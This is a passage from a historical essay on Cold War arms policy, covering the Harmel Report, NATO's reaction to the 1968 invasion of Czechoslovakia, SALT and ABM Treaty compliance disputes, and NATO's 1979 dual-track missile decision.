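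The report's vagueness was useful because allies could agree on the policy without agreeing on how likely the Soviet Union was to be sincere. In the hypothetical example at the start of this history, arming while negotiating was the best policy for any government that saw a 20 to 60 percent chance that its rival was sincere. An ally that put the chance at 25 percent and one that put it at 55 percent would both choose the hedge. They would still disagree about how many divisions to pay for and how much to offer in talks, which the report left to be settled later.

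### Czechoslovakia as the first test

On the night of 20 August 1968, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop the reforms of its communist leader, Alexander Dubček. By early October, NATO's permanent council had drafted an assessment, *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968). The council's members had "taken for granted" that they need not redefine the goals of defense and détente. They recommended limiting contacts with the political leaders of the invading countries, and judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to agree to force reductions in the foreseeable future. They said technical work on reductions should continue, but that seeming too eager to discuss them would suggest NATO was unwilling to face up to the invasion.

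*Memorandum of Conversation*, by the interpreters Toumayan and Sebastian, records the foreign ministers' discussion of the crisis over dinner in New York that month. Brosio told them that the political assessment treated the invasion as essentially defensive, an attempt to stop the erosion of the Soviet empire. He called the reports before them, in effect, a minimum consensus, and said that the allies still had to decide whether Soviet policy was on balance defensive or offensive. Joseph Luns of the Netherlands believed that Moscow had embarked on a new policy and might be tempted to go further. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, worried about the Soviet claim of a right to intervene in a socialist "Commonwealth", which had no geographical boundaries.

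Michel Debré, the French foreign minister, made the most probing objection to the modest military program the allies were considering. He argued that if the Soviet Union was preparing for conflict, a few more battalions were insignificant and the allies should be discussing American nuclear support. If it was acting defensively, the problem was political, and token military measures would only do harm. This is a good criticism of any hedge that settles for a little of everything. But Debré overlooked that the measures were also meant to reassure the allies themselves, and his colleagues did not accept his advice.

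In November the ministers announced in NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1968) that the countries in the integrated command would improve their troops, equipment and reserves. NATO members had reduced their contacts with the five countries that invaded Czechoslovakia, and the prospects for mutual force reductions had suffered a "severe set back". The political goal was still "secure, peaceful and mutually beneficial relations between East and West".

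An American assessment from 4 November, reprinted in CVCE's *Response of the NATO countries to the invasion of Czechoslovakia* (1968), found "far more promise than performance" in the improvements. Of the four or five European allies that had pledged something concrete, only Greece offered anything close to a clear net gain. Belgium had offered to postpone troop cuts, and Britain's pledges contained almost nothing new. West Germany had the most to fear but avoided large gestures that might support accusations that it wanted revenge for 1945. The doctrine survived its first test largely because the governments that had signed it had to do very little.

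### The offer to cut conventional forces

In June 1968, two months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, NATO ministers meeting in Reykjavik invited the Soviet Union and its allies to join a process leading to mutual and balanced force reductions. NATO's *Final Communiqué of the Ministerial Session of the North Atlantic Council* (1968) became known as the "Reykjavik Signal". After the invasion, a member of the British Parliament asked whether new military commitments would conflict with this offer. The foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, replied that the offer "still stands", although events had inevitably set it back (Hansard, 1968).

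The allies repeated the offer in 1969 and added conditions in May 1970; Hansard (1970) reprints the conditions. Reductions should not put either side at a military disadvantage, taking geography into account. They should be reciprocal and phased, cover foreign and local troops in the area, and be adequately verified. Talks opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without a treaty.

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which Kaplan says the Harmel Report inspired, moved faster than the Vienna talks and produced the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. Kaplan notes that Soviet leaders were anxious to conclude this agreement, unlike the one in Vienna, because they wanted recognition of their postwar borders. In return they accepted commitments on human rights and the free flow of information. NATO had the same doctrine in both negotiations, so what Moscow hoped to gain from each better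 explains why one succeeded and the other stalled.

### Whether the doctrine worked

Admirers of the report make large claims for it. Kaplan writes that it set NATO on a course that ultimately led to the end of the Cold War, and that the superpowers were "in effect" responding to its message when they ended the conflict. Shea, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, calls the report one of the alliance's landmark achievements.

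The documents cannot support Kaplan's claim about the Soviet Union because they were written by and for Western governments. They are excellent evidence of what those governments wanted and what they gave up to get a common text. But the October 1968 assessment admitted that what had happened in the Soviet Politburo was unknown and might never be known. The sequence of events is also weak evidence. Soviet tanks entered Prague eight months after NATO adopted the doctrine, which nobody takes as proof that it failed, and the treaties of the late 1980s, two decades and several Soviet leaders later, are no better as proof that it succeeded.

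Détente may also have alarmed Moscow. The same assessment listed as a likely Soviet motive the fear that Czechoslovakia was becoming dependent on foreign investment and world markets. Western governments regarded such contacts as a way to reduce tension, but a Soviet leader may have seen them as a way to detach an ally.

Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that the doctrine helped hold NATO together. France accepted a political role for the alliance less than two years after announcing its exit from the military command, and no member gave notice of withdrawal in 1969. *Crisis and Opportunity* (2004), a history of NATO in these years, concludes that the study restored the alliance's political purpose. It also credits the talks in which the United States, Britain and West Germany settled their disputes over strategy, troop numbers and costs.

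Even this effect is easy to exaggerate. In December 1967 the CIA already believed that every member except possibly France was determined to keep the alliance. But the American assessment of November 1968 described NATO as "in a state of disarray" on the eve of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. It attributed the recovery to the invasion, which had frightened the allies into taking NATO seriously again, and called the question of whether the Harmel study would have given the alliance a new purpose "at least for the moment, beside the point". Most likely, the report made it easier for the allies to stay together and Soviet behavior gave them a stronger reason to do so.

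### When one track should yield to the other

The Harmel formula of defense plus détente outlasted the circumstances that produced it. NATO applied it to nuclear missiles in 1979, and George Shultz, who became US secretary of state in 1982, made it central to his diplomacy. The historian Kieninger quotes him as saying that if you negotiate without strength, you will "get your head handed to you". Shultz also made the other half of the argument, which the ministers had left out in 1967. He thought that willingness to negotiate builds strength by giving it a constructive purpose, and that strength with no objective "loses its meaning".

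Shultz believed that rising tension called for more dialogue. Earlier administrations had practiced linkage, which made progress on one issue depend on Soviet behavior on others. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cut off almost all ties with Moscow, and the European allies worried that the superpowers were no longer talking. Shultz abandoned linkage because it let any crisis block agreements that both sides wanted. In January 1983 he told Reagan that talking would help Washington manage the relationship even if it never improved.

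Under that rule, the negotiating track should almost never yield. The ministers had not adopted such a rule in 1967. When Czechoslovakia was invaded in 1968, their governments cited the Harmel Report while reducing contacts and waiting for a better moment to discuss troop cuts. Shultz could defend the opposite course with the report's same two functions, defense and détente. The Harmel Report did not settle whether talks are a reward that a rival should lose for bad behavior or a precaution that matters most when the rival is behaving badly, and the choice between the two courses depends on that question.

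## Arms control under détente and the record of compliance

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their most dangerous weapons, and the Soviet Union took advantage of several of the agreements. It put more warheads on each missile, which the agreements allowed and the United States had done first. It also built a radar that broke one treaty and ran a secret biological weapons program that broke another. The United States found the radar by satellite years before the Soviets could finish it, but the West had no firm proof of the biological program until a scientist defected in 1989.

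### What the 1972 agreements froze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defenses against long-range missiles. It allowed each country 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100 (Arms Control Association, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*), which was far too few to protect a whole country.

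The second agreement, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), covered offensive missiles and was to last five years. It froze the number of launchers, meaning land silos and submarine missile tubes. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The United States could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. The freeze did not cover bombers or missiles with too short a range to travel between the two countries, so the Soviet SS-20 later fell outside the limits.

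Nixon accepted the lower numbers partly because American forces had more warheads and better technology, according to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history. He also had little choice. Cameron describes a Congress so tired of military spending after Vietnam that the Senate had funded Nixon's missile defense system in 1969 by a single vote. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year, according to an Arms Control Wonk (2016) essay. A freeze therefore stopped the Soviets from adding launchers at a time when the United States was adding none. Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal but could not get a better one.

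The administration kept an arming track alongside the freeze by continuing to develop a new land-based missile (the MX), a new submarine missile (Trident) and the B-1 bomber, all of which the agreement permitted. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird insisted on these programs. The American delegation also warned that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years, the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The two sides had reached no such agreement when the five years ended in 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

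### Checking from orbit

Neither agreement allowed inspectors. Each country would monitor the other with its own national technical means, chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide weapons from them. They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could raise suspicions about the other.

This method suited some weapons much better than others. Satellites can count missile silos reliably because silos are large and take months to dig, but they cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. That is probably one reason the agreement limited launchers rather than warheads.

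The agreement left other gaps. It banned turning silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". The Americans announced their own definition and said they expected Moscow to take it into account. After failing to get a ban on mobile land-based missiles, they also declared that such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet delegation declared that it had a right to extra submarines if America's allies built more, and the Americans rejected this claim. Each side could learn from such statements what would cause a quarrel, but the other side's statements did not bind it, so ignoring one was not a violation.

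### More warheads on the same missiles

A missile with independently targeted warheads can attack several places from one silo. The United States put its first such land-based missiles on alert in August 1970 and by mid-1975 had 550 of them, with up to three warheads each. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later called these warheads "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers".

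Some State Department officials supported a ban on multiple warheads, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it. Kieninger argues in *Diverting the Arms Race* that Nixon and Kissinger hoped to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. Soviet multiple-warhead missiles entered service in 1974. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to show that the new missiles were large enough to carry four, six or eight warheads each, and that by the middle of the decade the Soviet Union was adding about 500 land-based warheads a year. Kissinger tried to negotiate limits on multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and 1974, but the United States had already deployed its own and could no longer offer to forgo them.

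| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Land-based missile launchers, 1980 | about 1,050 | 1,398 |
| Strategic warheads, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,550 |
| Strategic warheads, 1980 | about 9,000 | 6,000 to 8,500 |

The Soviet Union had fewer silos in 1980 than in 1972 largely because it was exchanging old land-based launchers for submarine tubes. If it had used the exchange rule for all 210 of its extra tubes, it would have kept 1,408 silos. Its total force hardly changed. In 1972 it had 2,358 missile launchers and about 157 bombers, or roughly 2,500 in all. Friel, writing during the next round of talks, also put the Soviet total at just over 2,500. Over the same years the number of Soviet warheads roughly tripled.

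The warhead counts are much less certain than the launcher counts. The Pentagon publicly credited the Soviet Union with 6,000 warheads at the start of 1980. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate 7,488 at the end of that year. The British government told Parliament in December 1980 that the number was about 8,500 (Hansard, 1980), but it assumed that every missile carried its maximum load. Norris and Cochran also believe that the Pentagon's public figures, which the table uses for the United States, were too low for both countries.

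Neither country violated the Interim Agreement by adding warheads, because the agreement limited what satellites could count, and they could not count warheads. The United States gained from the resulting competition for a few years because it had the technology first, and the Soviet Union gained later because its missiles were bigger.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would eventually stand 30 stories high. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inside could also help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

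Soviet officials said that the Siberian radar was for tracking objects in space. Gertz (1985) reports in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* that American officials had taken the matter to the joint commission by August 1985, but Moscow did not change its explanation.

Both governments were more candid in their internal files from 1986, which are now open, than in public at the time. In June the CIA concluded that the radar would close the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and to be near transport. In December Katayev (1986), an arms expert on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The Americans were right that the radar violated the treaty, but their own analysts did not think it was meant for a nationwide missile defense. The CIA report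 stayed secret until 2000. In the meantime, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* notes, the radar strengthened the Reagan administration's case for its own missile defense program.

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to see the site. Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and that nobody tried to stop them. The next month Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but Shultz told him that only dismantling the radar would be enough. In November five senior Soviet officials advised continuing to use the violation as a bargaining chip, seeking American concessions in return for action on the radar. In their paper, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, they also complained about a new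 American radar in Greenland.

Washington refused to make concessions in return for the radar's removal. At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the Americans said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was dismantled, and that they might formally declare a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets suggested turning the site into a space research center. According to an American account in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, one Soviet official informally proposed that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space, and said that a Kremlin faction strongly opposed destroying it.

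In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman finds this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper. The Soviets began dismantling the radar in the spring of 1990.

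Satellites had detected the violation within the first year of the dispute, but getting it corrected took about six more. The delay did limited harm because the radar never entered service and the United States still had thousands of warheads, far more than any defense built around one radar could have stopped. The United States could therefore wait without much risk, and it even signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the dispute continued. Gorbachev gave way when he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons more than the radar.

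### The biological weapons ban

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons program, and it then destroyed its stockpiles, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Britain proposed an international ban, which Moscow at first opposed and then accepted in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that the British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research. The Americans and Soviets removed both when they negotiated the final text. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

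At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program. Several ministries took part, along with Biopreparat, a new organization that was civilian in name. The whole effort violated the convention from 1975, when the treaty took effect.

The United States may have given Moscow an excuse. After the 1969 renunciation, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the American program was secretly continuing. The White House found out in early 1971, and the deception stopped by midyear. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, reports that the campaign may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were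 cheating. In later testimony, after interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers available to him do not mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but could not prove it. Satellites helped much less than they did with the radar. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that any country with a large drug and biotechnology industry has buildings and expertise that could also serve a weapons program.

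The proof came in late October 1989, days after Shevardnadze's admission about the radar, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the program. The British and American governments protested in March 1990. Between May 1990 and July 1991, their leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about it as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied that it existed.

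In January 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons program under American pressure and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to give British and American experts access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to arrange this access until the two sides gave up in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military sites were still closed, so outsiders could not tell whether offensive work continued there.

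The radar and biological weapons cases suggest that a breach matters less when the other side can see it and has kept enough strength to wait for a correction. The United States had both advantages in the radar dispute. In the biological weapons case, it could see little and had given up its own program before the treaty existed. It could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and keeping biological weapons as a safeguard would have defeated the purpose of the ban. But the United States was not ready to restart its program, and the Soviet Union gained a capability that the United States had renounced.

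The comparison cannot separate the effects of the two advantages, because the United States had both in the radar case and neither in the biological weapons case. Visibility probably mattered more. The Americans could press Gorbachev publicly about a radar that visiting congressmen had photographed, but he could deny everything about biological weapons. Political timing also played a part. By 1990 and 1991 Gorbachev was losing control of his military and country, and Leitenberg notes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to him.

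### SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan

Negotiations to replace the Interim Agreement began in November 1972 and took almost seven years. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each country to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. It also banned adding warheads to existing types of missile, which began to close the gap that the 1972 agreement had left.

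That November, *Outlasting SALT II and Preparing for SALT III*, a study for the US Air Force by Hoehn (1979), asked whether the American political system could compete and cooperate with the Soviet Union at the same time, instead of "merely switching intermittently from one course to the other". Hoehn recommended research that would give the United States new options while staying within the treaty's limits.

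A month later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Carter still said the United States would observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, Brezhnev made a similar promise, and Reagan continued the arrangement despite having campaigned against the treaty. The United States gave up its commitment in 1986, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

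The invasion of Afghanistan kept SALT II from being ratified, but both sides continued to observe the restraint it was meant to bring. Carter could punish the Soviet Union by refusing to ratify the treaty, but abandoning its limits would have freed Soviet forces as well as American ones. The informal promise was also easier to leave, because by 1986 neither government had to give formal notice or show that its supreme interests were in danger, both of which the Interim Agreement had required.

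### Whether Moscow gained ground

Critics of détente argue that the United States restrained itself while the Soviet Union used the time to get ahead. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, notes in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that American officials expected the ABM Treaty to discourage a large Soviet offensive force. According to Trachtenberg, the greatest buildup of Soviet missiles able to destroy American ones came after Moscow signed it. On this view, the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to hold back American technology where its own lagged. Trachtenberg also sees the record of Soviet cheating as proof that the two sides never shared the same goals.

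Critics were already making a similar case in the 1970s. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B challenged the CIA's estimates, and its conclusions influenced later estimates. By the end of the decade, many American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own 1,400.

The critics were right that the buildup followed the treaty and that the 1972 limits did not stop it, but the treaty did not cause it. The Soviet records Podvig used, which Katayev collected, show that engineers began developing the three main multiple-warhead missiles in 1969 and 1970, after a bitter internal debate about nuclear strategy. They also show that the new missiles were much less accurate than Washington believed. American intelligence estimated that the improved versions would typically land within 220 to 280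 meters of their targets, but in Soviet tests they typically landed within about 400 meters. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability to destroy American silos that the CIA had credited it with a decade earlier.

Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union mainly wanted missiles that could survive an attack and strike back. This is harder to establish, since a missile built to retaliate can also strike first. Soviet engineers recorded the test results for their own use, which makes the results strong evidence of what the missiles could do. They are weaker evidence of what the leadership would have done with better missiles.

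Defenders of the agreements can reply that the limits made Soviet forces more predictable. American intelligence knew the number of Soviet launchers well, and the number of silos and mobile land-based launchers stayed at almost exactly 1,398 from 1980 to 1990. In 1974, American forecasts for Soviet land-based warheads in the mid-1980s ranged from about 7,000 to 14,000. Between 1975 and 1979, as the SALT II limits took shape, the range narrowed to between 6,500 and 9,000. In 1981 and 1982, analysts assumed that Moscow would ignore SALT II, and they forecast about 10,000 warheads by 1988. Moscow actually planned for 6,200 to 6,500 throughout the 1980s.

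These forecasts suggest that limits helped American planners rule out the worst cases, although better intelligence about the new missiles may also have narrowed the range of forecasts. They do not show that the limits restrained the Soviet Union. Podvig thinks internal plans and the cost of converting silos, not necessarily the treaties, determined the size of the force. The years after 1986 fit that view. The United States had dropped SALT II, but the Soviet Union did not add launchers, and by Norris and Cochran's estimate its warhead count grew only 13 percent between the end of 1986 and its peak in 1989.

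The compliance record shows that the Soviet Union built a radar in a prohibited location and roughly when the United States noticed, but not what either country would have built without a treaty. The closest thing to such evidence is a Soviet proposal, made before SALT II, for missiles with as many as 38 warheads instead of ten. SALT II's ban on adding warheads would have ruled them out, and the Soviet Union never built them. Podvig counts this as a possible success for arms control, but adds that the designers may have realized that such missiles were impractical.

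## How NATO's 1979 decision was designed and carried out

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that the SALT limits did not cover. It carried three warheads and could fly more than 5,000 kilometers, far enough to reach every West European capital from deep inside Soviet territory. Its crews moved it on a launch vehicle, so it was much harder to find and destroy than a missile in a silo. NATO had aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons to Soviet targets, but no land-based missiles of similar range in Europe.

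The dual-track decision was the alliance's answer.

### Why the SS-20 worried West Germany

Soviet missiles had threatened Western Europe for years before the SS-20. But by the late 1970s, the Soviet Union had also matched the United States in long-range weapons. West German officials doubted that any American president would now risk American cities to save Europe, so they paid closer attention to the balance of weapons in Europe.

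In October 1978, the West German diplomat Klaus Blech told American officials that if a war in Europe turned nuclear, NATO would run out of longer-range weapons based there before the Soviet Union did. NATO would then have to decide whether to use America's own long-range missiles well before Moscow faced a similar choice. Blech said this danger lay in the 1980s and was not immediate. Lutsch quotes the American record of his account in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*.

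Britain and France had nuclear weapons, but West Germany had renounced them and depended on an American promise of protection. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) presents declassified American papers on how the allies dealt with this. In one, Blech complains that West Germany "had to be strong enough to beat Russians, but weaker than Luxembourg".

Other Western officials were less alarmed. British diplomats thought the West Germans had "overreacted", but supported new missiles to avoid a "problem of confidence". In August 1979 Arva Floyd, a State Department intelligence analyst, disputed the view that the SS-20 went far beyond Soviet defensive needs. Floyd believed that Soviet planners wanted it as insurance, to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if a conventional air offensive failed to do so. West Germany housed about half of those weapons, so it had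 reason to worry even if Floyd was right.

### From Schmidt's speech to Guadeloupe

On 28 October 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, called for a military balance within Europe in a speech in London. Schmidt argued that SALT had made the American pledge to defend Europe with nuclear weapons less credible, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze. Draber (2014), in *NATO’s 1979 Dual-Track Decision*, treats the 1979 decision as NATO's response to Schmidt's call for a balance. Also in October 1977, NATO set up a High Level Group of officials to study its nuclear forces in Europe. By spring 1978 the group favored an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in long-range weapons, but it had not defined what that meant, and President Jimmy Carter's administration had not endorsed it.

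A quarrel over the neutron bomb made the question harder for Washington to put off. The bomb was a warhead for artillery and short-range missiles, designed to kill mainly through radiation. In 1978 Carter postponed its production after the allies had argued for months about whether to deploy it. In *Elusive Equality*, Vigil (2014) accuses Carter of bungling the affair. According to Lutsch, Schmidt's government preferred longer-range missiles and worked to have the neutron bomb postponed indefinitely, while appearing to agree in principle to accept it. Whoever was more responsible, Carter now had a stronger reason to show that the United States could lead the alliance on nuclear weapons.

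On 5 and 6 January 1979, Carter and Schmidt met the British prime minister, James Callaghan, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. Schmidt had been privately pressing Washington for informal summits like this one (Spohr, 2015, *Helmut Schmidt and the shaping of Western security in the late 1970s*). In the closed talks, he said that NATO's series of possible responses to an attack had a "missing link".

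Carter publicly praised the "almost unprecedented harmony" among the four leaders, in remarks reproduced by The American Presidency Project. But in a private note that Lutsch quotes, he was "somewhat concerned about the attitude of Helmut toward appeasing the Soviets". Helmut Schmidt had done the most to raise the alarm about Soviet missiles, yet Carter saw him as the leader most inclined to appease Moscow. Schmidt wanted both new missiles and good relations with the East, and an ally could easily notice only one of these aims.

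### The terms of the decision

In August 1978, the Carter administration compared four policies: roughly the status quo, new missiles alone, arms control alone, and missiles and arms control together. According to Burr, the review found that the combination had the fewest serious drawbacks. Missiles alone might badly damage East-West relations, and the status quo would do too little for West Germany. State Department officials added that Bonn needed arms control as a "cover" for supporting the missiles.

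Of the 572 single-warhead missiles in NATO's communiqué, 108 were Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that would replace an older, shorter-range Pershing. The other 464 were cruise missiles, which fly like small, pilotless jets and take much longer to arrive. According to *The Dual Track Decision and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Force Treaty* (Sherrett, 1992), the Pershing II had a range of about 1,100 miles (1,800 kilometers) and was accurate enough to destroy hardened command posts. All the Pershing IIs would go to West Germany, and the cruise missiles would go to West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands (Congressional Research Service, 1983).

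The United States would also withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads from Europe as soon as it could. The 572 new warheads had to fit within the reduced total, so the United States would eventually have to remove about 1,572 older ones. This let ministers say that they were not relying more on nuclear weapons. The concession had little military effect, because the warheads were outdated and the Pentagon had wanted to remove them for years.

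The ministers wanted limits on Soviet missiles in return for limits on American ones. The United States would negotiate directly with the Soviet Union, beginning with land-based missiles. Any agreement had to be verifiable and give both countries equal ceilings and equal rights. Since the Soviet Union already had about 140 SS-20s and the United States had nothing comparable in Europe, equality would require Moscow to give up existing missiles in exchange for limits on planned American ones.

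The 1983 start date for deployment came from the production schedule, not the communiqué. The missiles would not be ready earlier, and Sherrett writes that the allies meant to use the interval for negotiations.

### A conditional threat with a date

NATO was threatening to deploy the missiles unless the Soviet Union agreed to limits before they were ready. If the talks stalled, deployment would go ahead, so Moscow could not prevent it merely by refusing to agree. An early agreement could reduce the number of missiles deployed or cancel the deployment entirely.

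Denmark and the Netherlands tried to change the default in November 1979. The Danish representative wanted to postpone the decision for six months while NATO demanded a freeze on SS-20s. The Dutch wanted to approve production but leave deployment until the allies had reviewed the talks. The Dutch plan would have required the alliance to decide again, probably when Moscow was offering something attractive. David Aaron, who spoke for the White House, replied that Congress would not pay for missiles that nobody had agreed to deploy.

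The plan's first weakness was that NATO was bargaining with missiles it did not yet have. British officials feared that talks would become "an excuse not to go ahead" with the missiles, and the Americans privately acknowledged that their leverage depended on unfinished programs. To strengthen the threat, the High Level Group insisted on more than a "token" force. It claimed that a deployment of the proposed size would give Moscow the incentive to negotiate seriously, a forecast Burr considers mistaken. The group also deliberately kept the force far below the 3,900 warheads it expected the Soviet Union to have on comparable weapons by the mid-1980s. Matching that number might have suggested that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe without American long-range forces, as West Germany feared.

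The promised reward was also vague. According to the summary in German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision (December 12, 1979)* (1979), deployment of the new missiles depended on whether SS-20 deployment had stopped by 1983. The communiqué itself did not state that stopping would be enough, or how many SS-20s Moscow would have to remove to cancel a given number of American missiles. Like the Harmel formula, the ministers' promise to re-examine how many missiles they needed could mean different things to different allies, but Moscow could not tell what it would get for complying.

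The date also gave the Soviet Union a reason to aim its diplomacy at Western parliaments. On 6 October 1979 Brezhnev offered to reduce medium-range weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. The offer left open whether SS-20 deployment would continue, and the allies did not take it up. Even so, two of the five host countries hesitated at the December meeting. Belgium said it would accept its missiles in six months if the talks had made no progress, and the Netherlands put off its decision for two years.

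### Managing Moscow and managing allies

The declassified papers contain a great deal about West German confidence in the United States and NATO. In October 1978 an American official told the West Germans that only "perceptions" of the strategic situation had changed. A West German defense official replied that "reality was changed". An American paper prepared for meetings in April 1979 said that the "greatest danger" was that West Germany would begin to question whether it could rely on the United States and NATO. Its writers thought it too candid to show the allies without changes.

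The government's 1978 review estimated how Moscow might respond to new missiles, but Burr points out that it left out their possible effect on the wider US-Soviet relationship. Officials also thought about voters. Someone proposed a secret CIA propaganda campaign to make the missiles more acceptable by publicizing the Soviet threat, but the agency's leaders turned it down.

The papers suggest that Washington agreed to deploy new weapons mainly to reassure its allies, but that ideas about fighting or deterring a war with the Soviet Union had more influence on which weapons it chose. The High Level Group wanted missiles that could reach Soviet territory, so that Moscow would have no "sanctuary" from which to attack Western Europe. It valued the Pershing II because it could hit "time-urgent targets", presumably including missile sites. Alliance politics determined much of where the missiles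 were based, because West Germany had refused to be the only country on the continent to accept them.

This conclusion needs some caution because many of the papers record conversations among allies, which tended to focus on the alliance's own problems. Officials also adjusted their arguments to their listeners. In November 1979, for example, Aaron warned that Moscow might believe it had separated America's defense from Europe's, an argument that Burr says catered to West German thinking. When Burr published the collection in 2009, the American records of the December ministerial meeting and the final decision document were still secret, and censors had removed most of the High Level Group's deployment plan. The available papers are good evidence of what officials feared and what each government would accept, but not of whether the threat impressed Soviet leaders.

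### The zero option

In September 1979 the officials preparing NATO's arms control offer told ministers that arms control must be "a complement to, not a substitute for" new missiles, and that the need for missiles "stands on its own". If so, NATO should have kept some of the missiles whatever the Soviet Union conceded, but the ministers never ruled out giving up all of them. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), a one-line summary of the meeting, even describes the purpose of the talks as "to obviate the need for such deployments".

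Lutsch calls this a paradox and attributes it to a lack of political will. The allies had two reasons for the missiles. One was to fill a gap in NATO's possible responses to an attack, which would remain even if every SS-20 disappeared. The other was to respond to the SS-20, which made it reasonable to trade all the new missiles for all the SS-20s. Lutsch reports that West German officials compared the communiqué with the secret decision document, and that the public version had left out or reworded parts of the strategic case for the missiles, so the public got a less complete explanation of why NATO might need them even without the SS-20.

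The Dutch at first favored a zero option under which NATO would deploy no missiles even if Moscow kept some of its own. In NATO's working groups, West German delegates consistently opposed even the possibility of a zero option, but in mid-September 1979 their government accepted a mutual zero as a possible result. In November the Dutch representative persuaded the allies to mention a "zero deployment" option, which he described as theoretical. A government with many antinuclear voters could hardly propose talks while admitting that no Soviet concession would prevent deployment.

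Lutsch argues that Schmidt accepted this risk because he expected that the Soviet Union would never agree to zero. That made the option look like a way to win over voters without giving up much, and for several years it was. But in 1987 the Soviet Union did agree, and NATO had to give up missiles that its own experts had called necessary.

Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made a similar calculation in October 1981. He told the National Security Council that Moscow would "certainly reject" a zero proposal, but that the United States would look like the "White Hats" either way. On 18 November Reagan publicly offered to cancel all the new American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nitze that he could not believe Reagan was serious.

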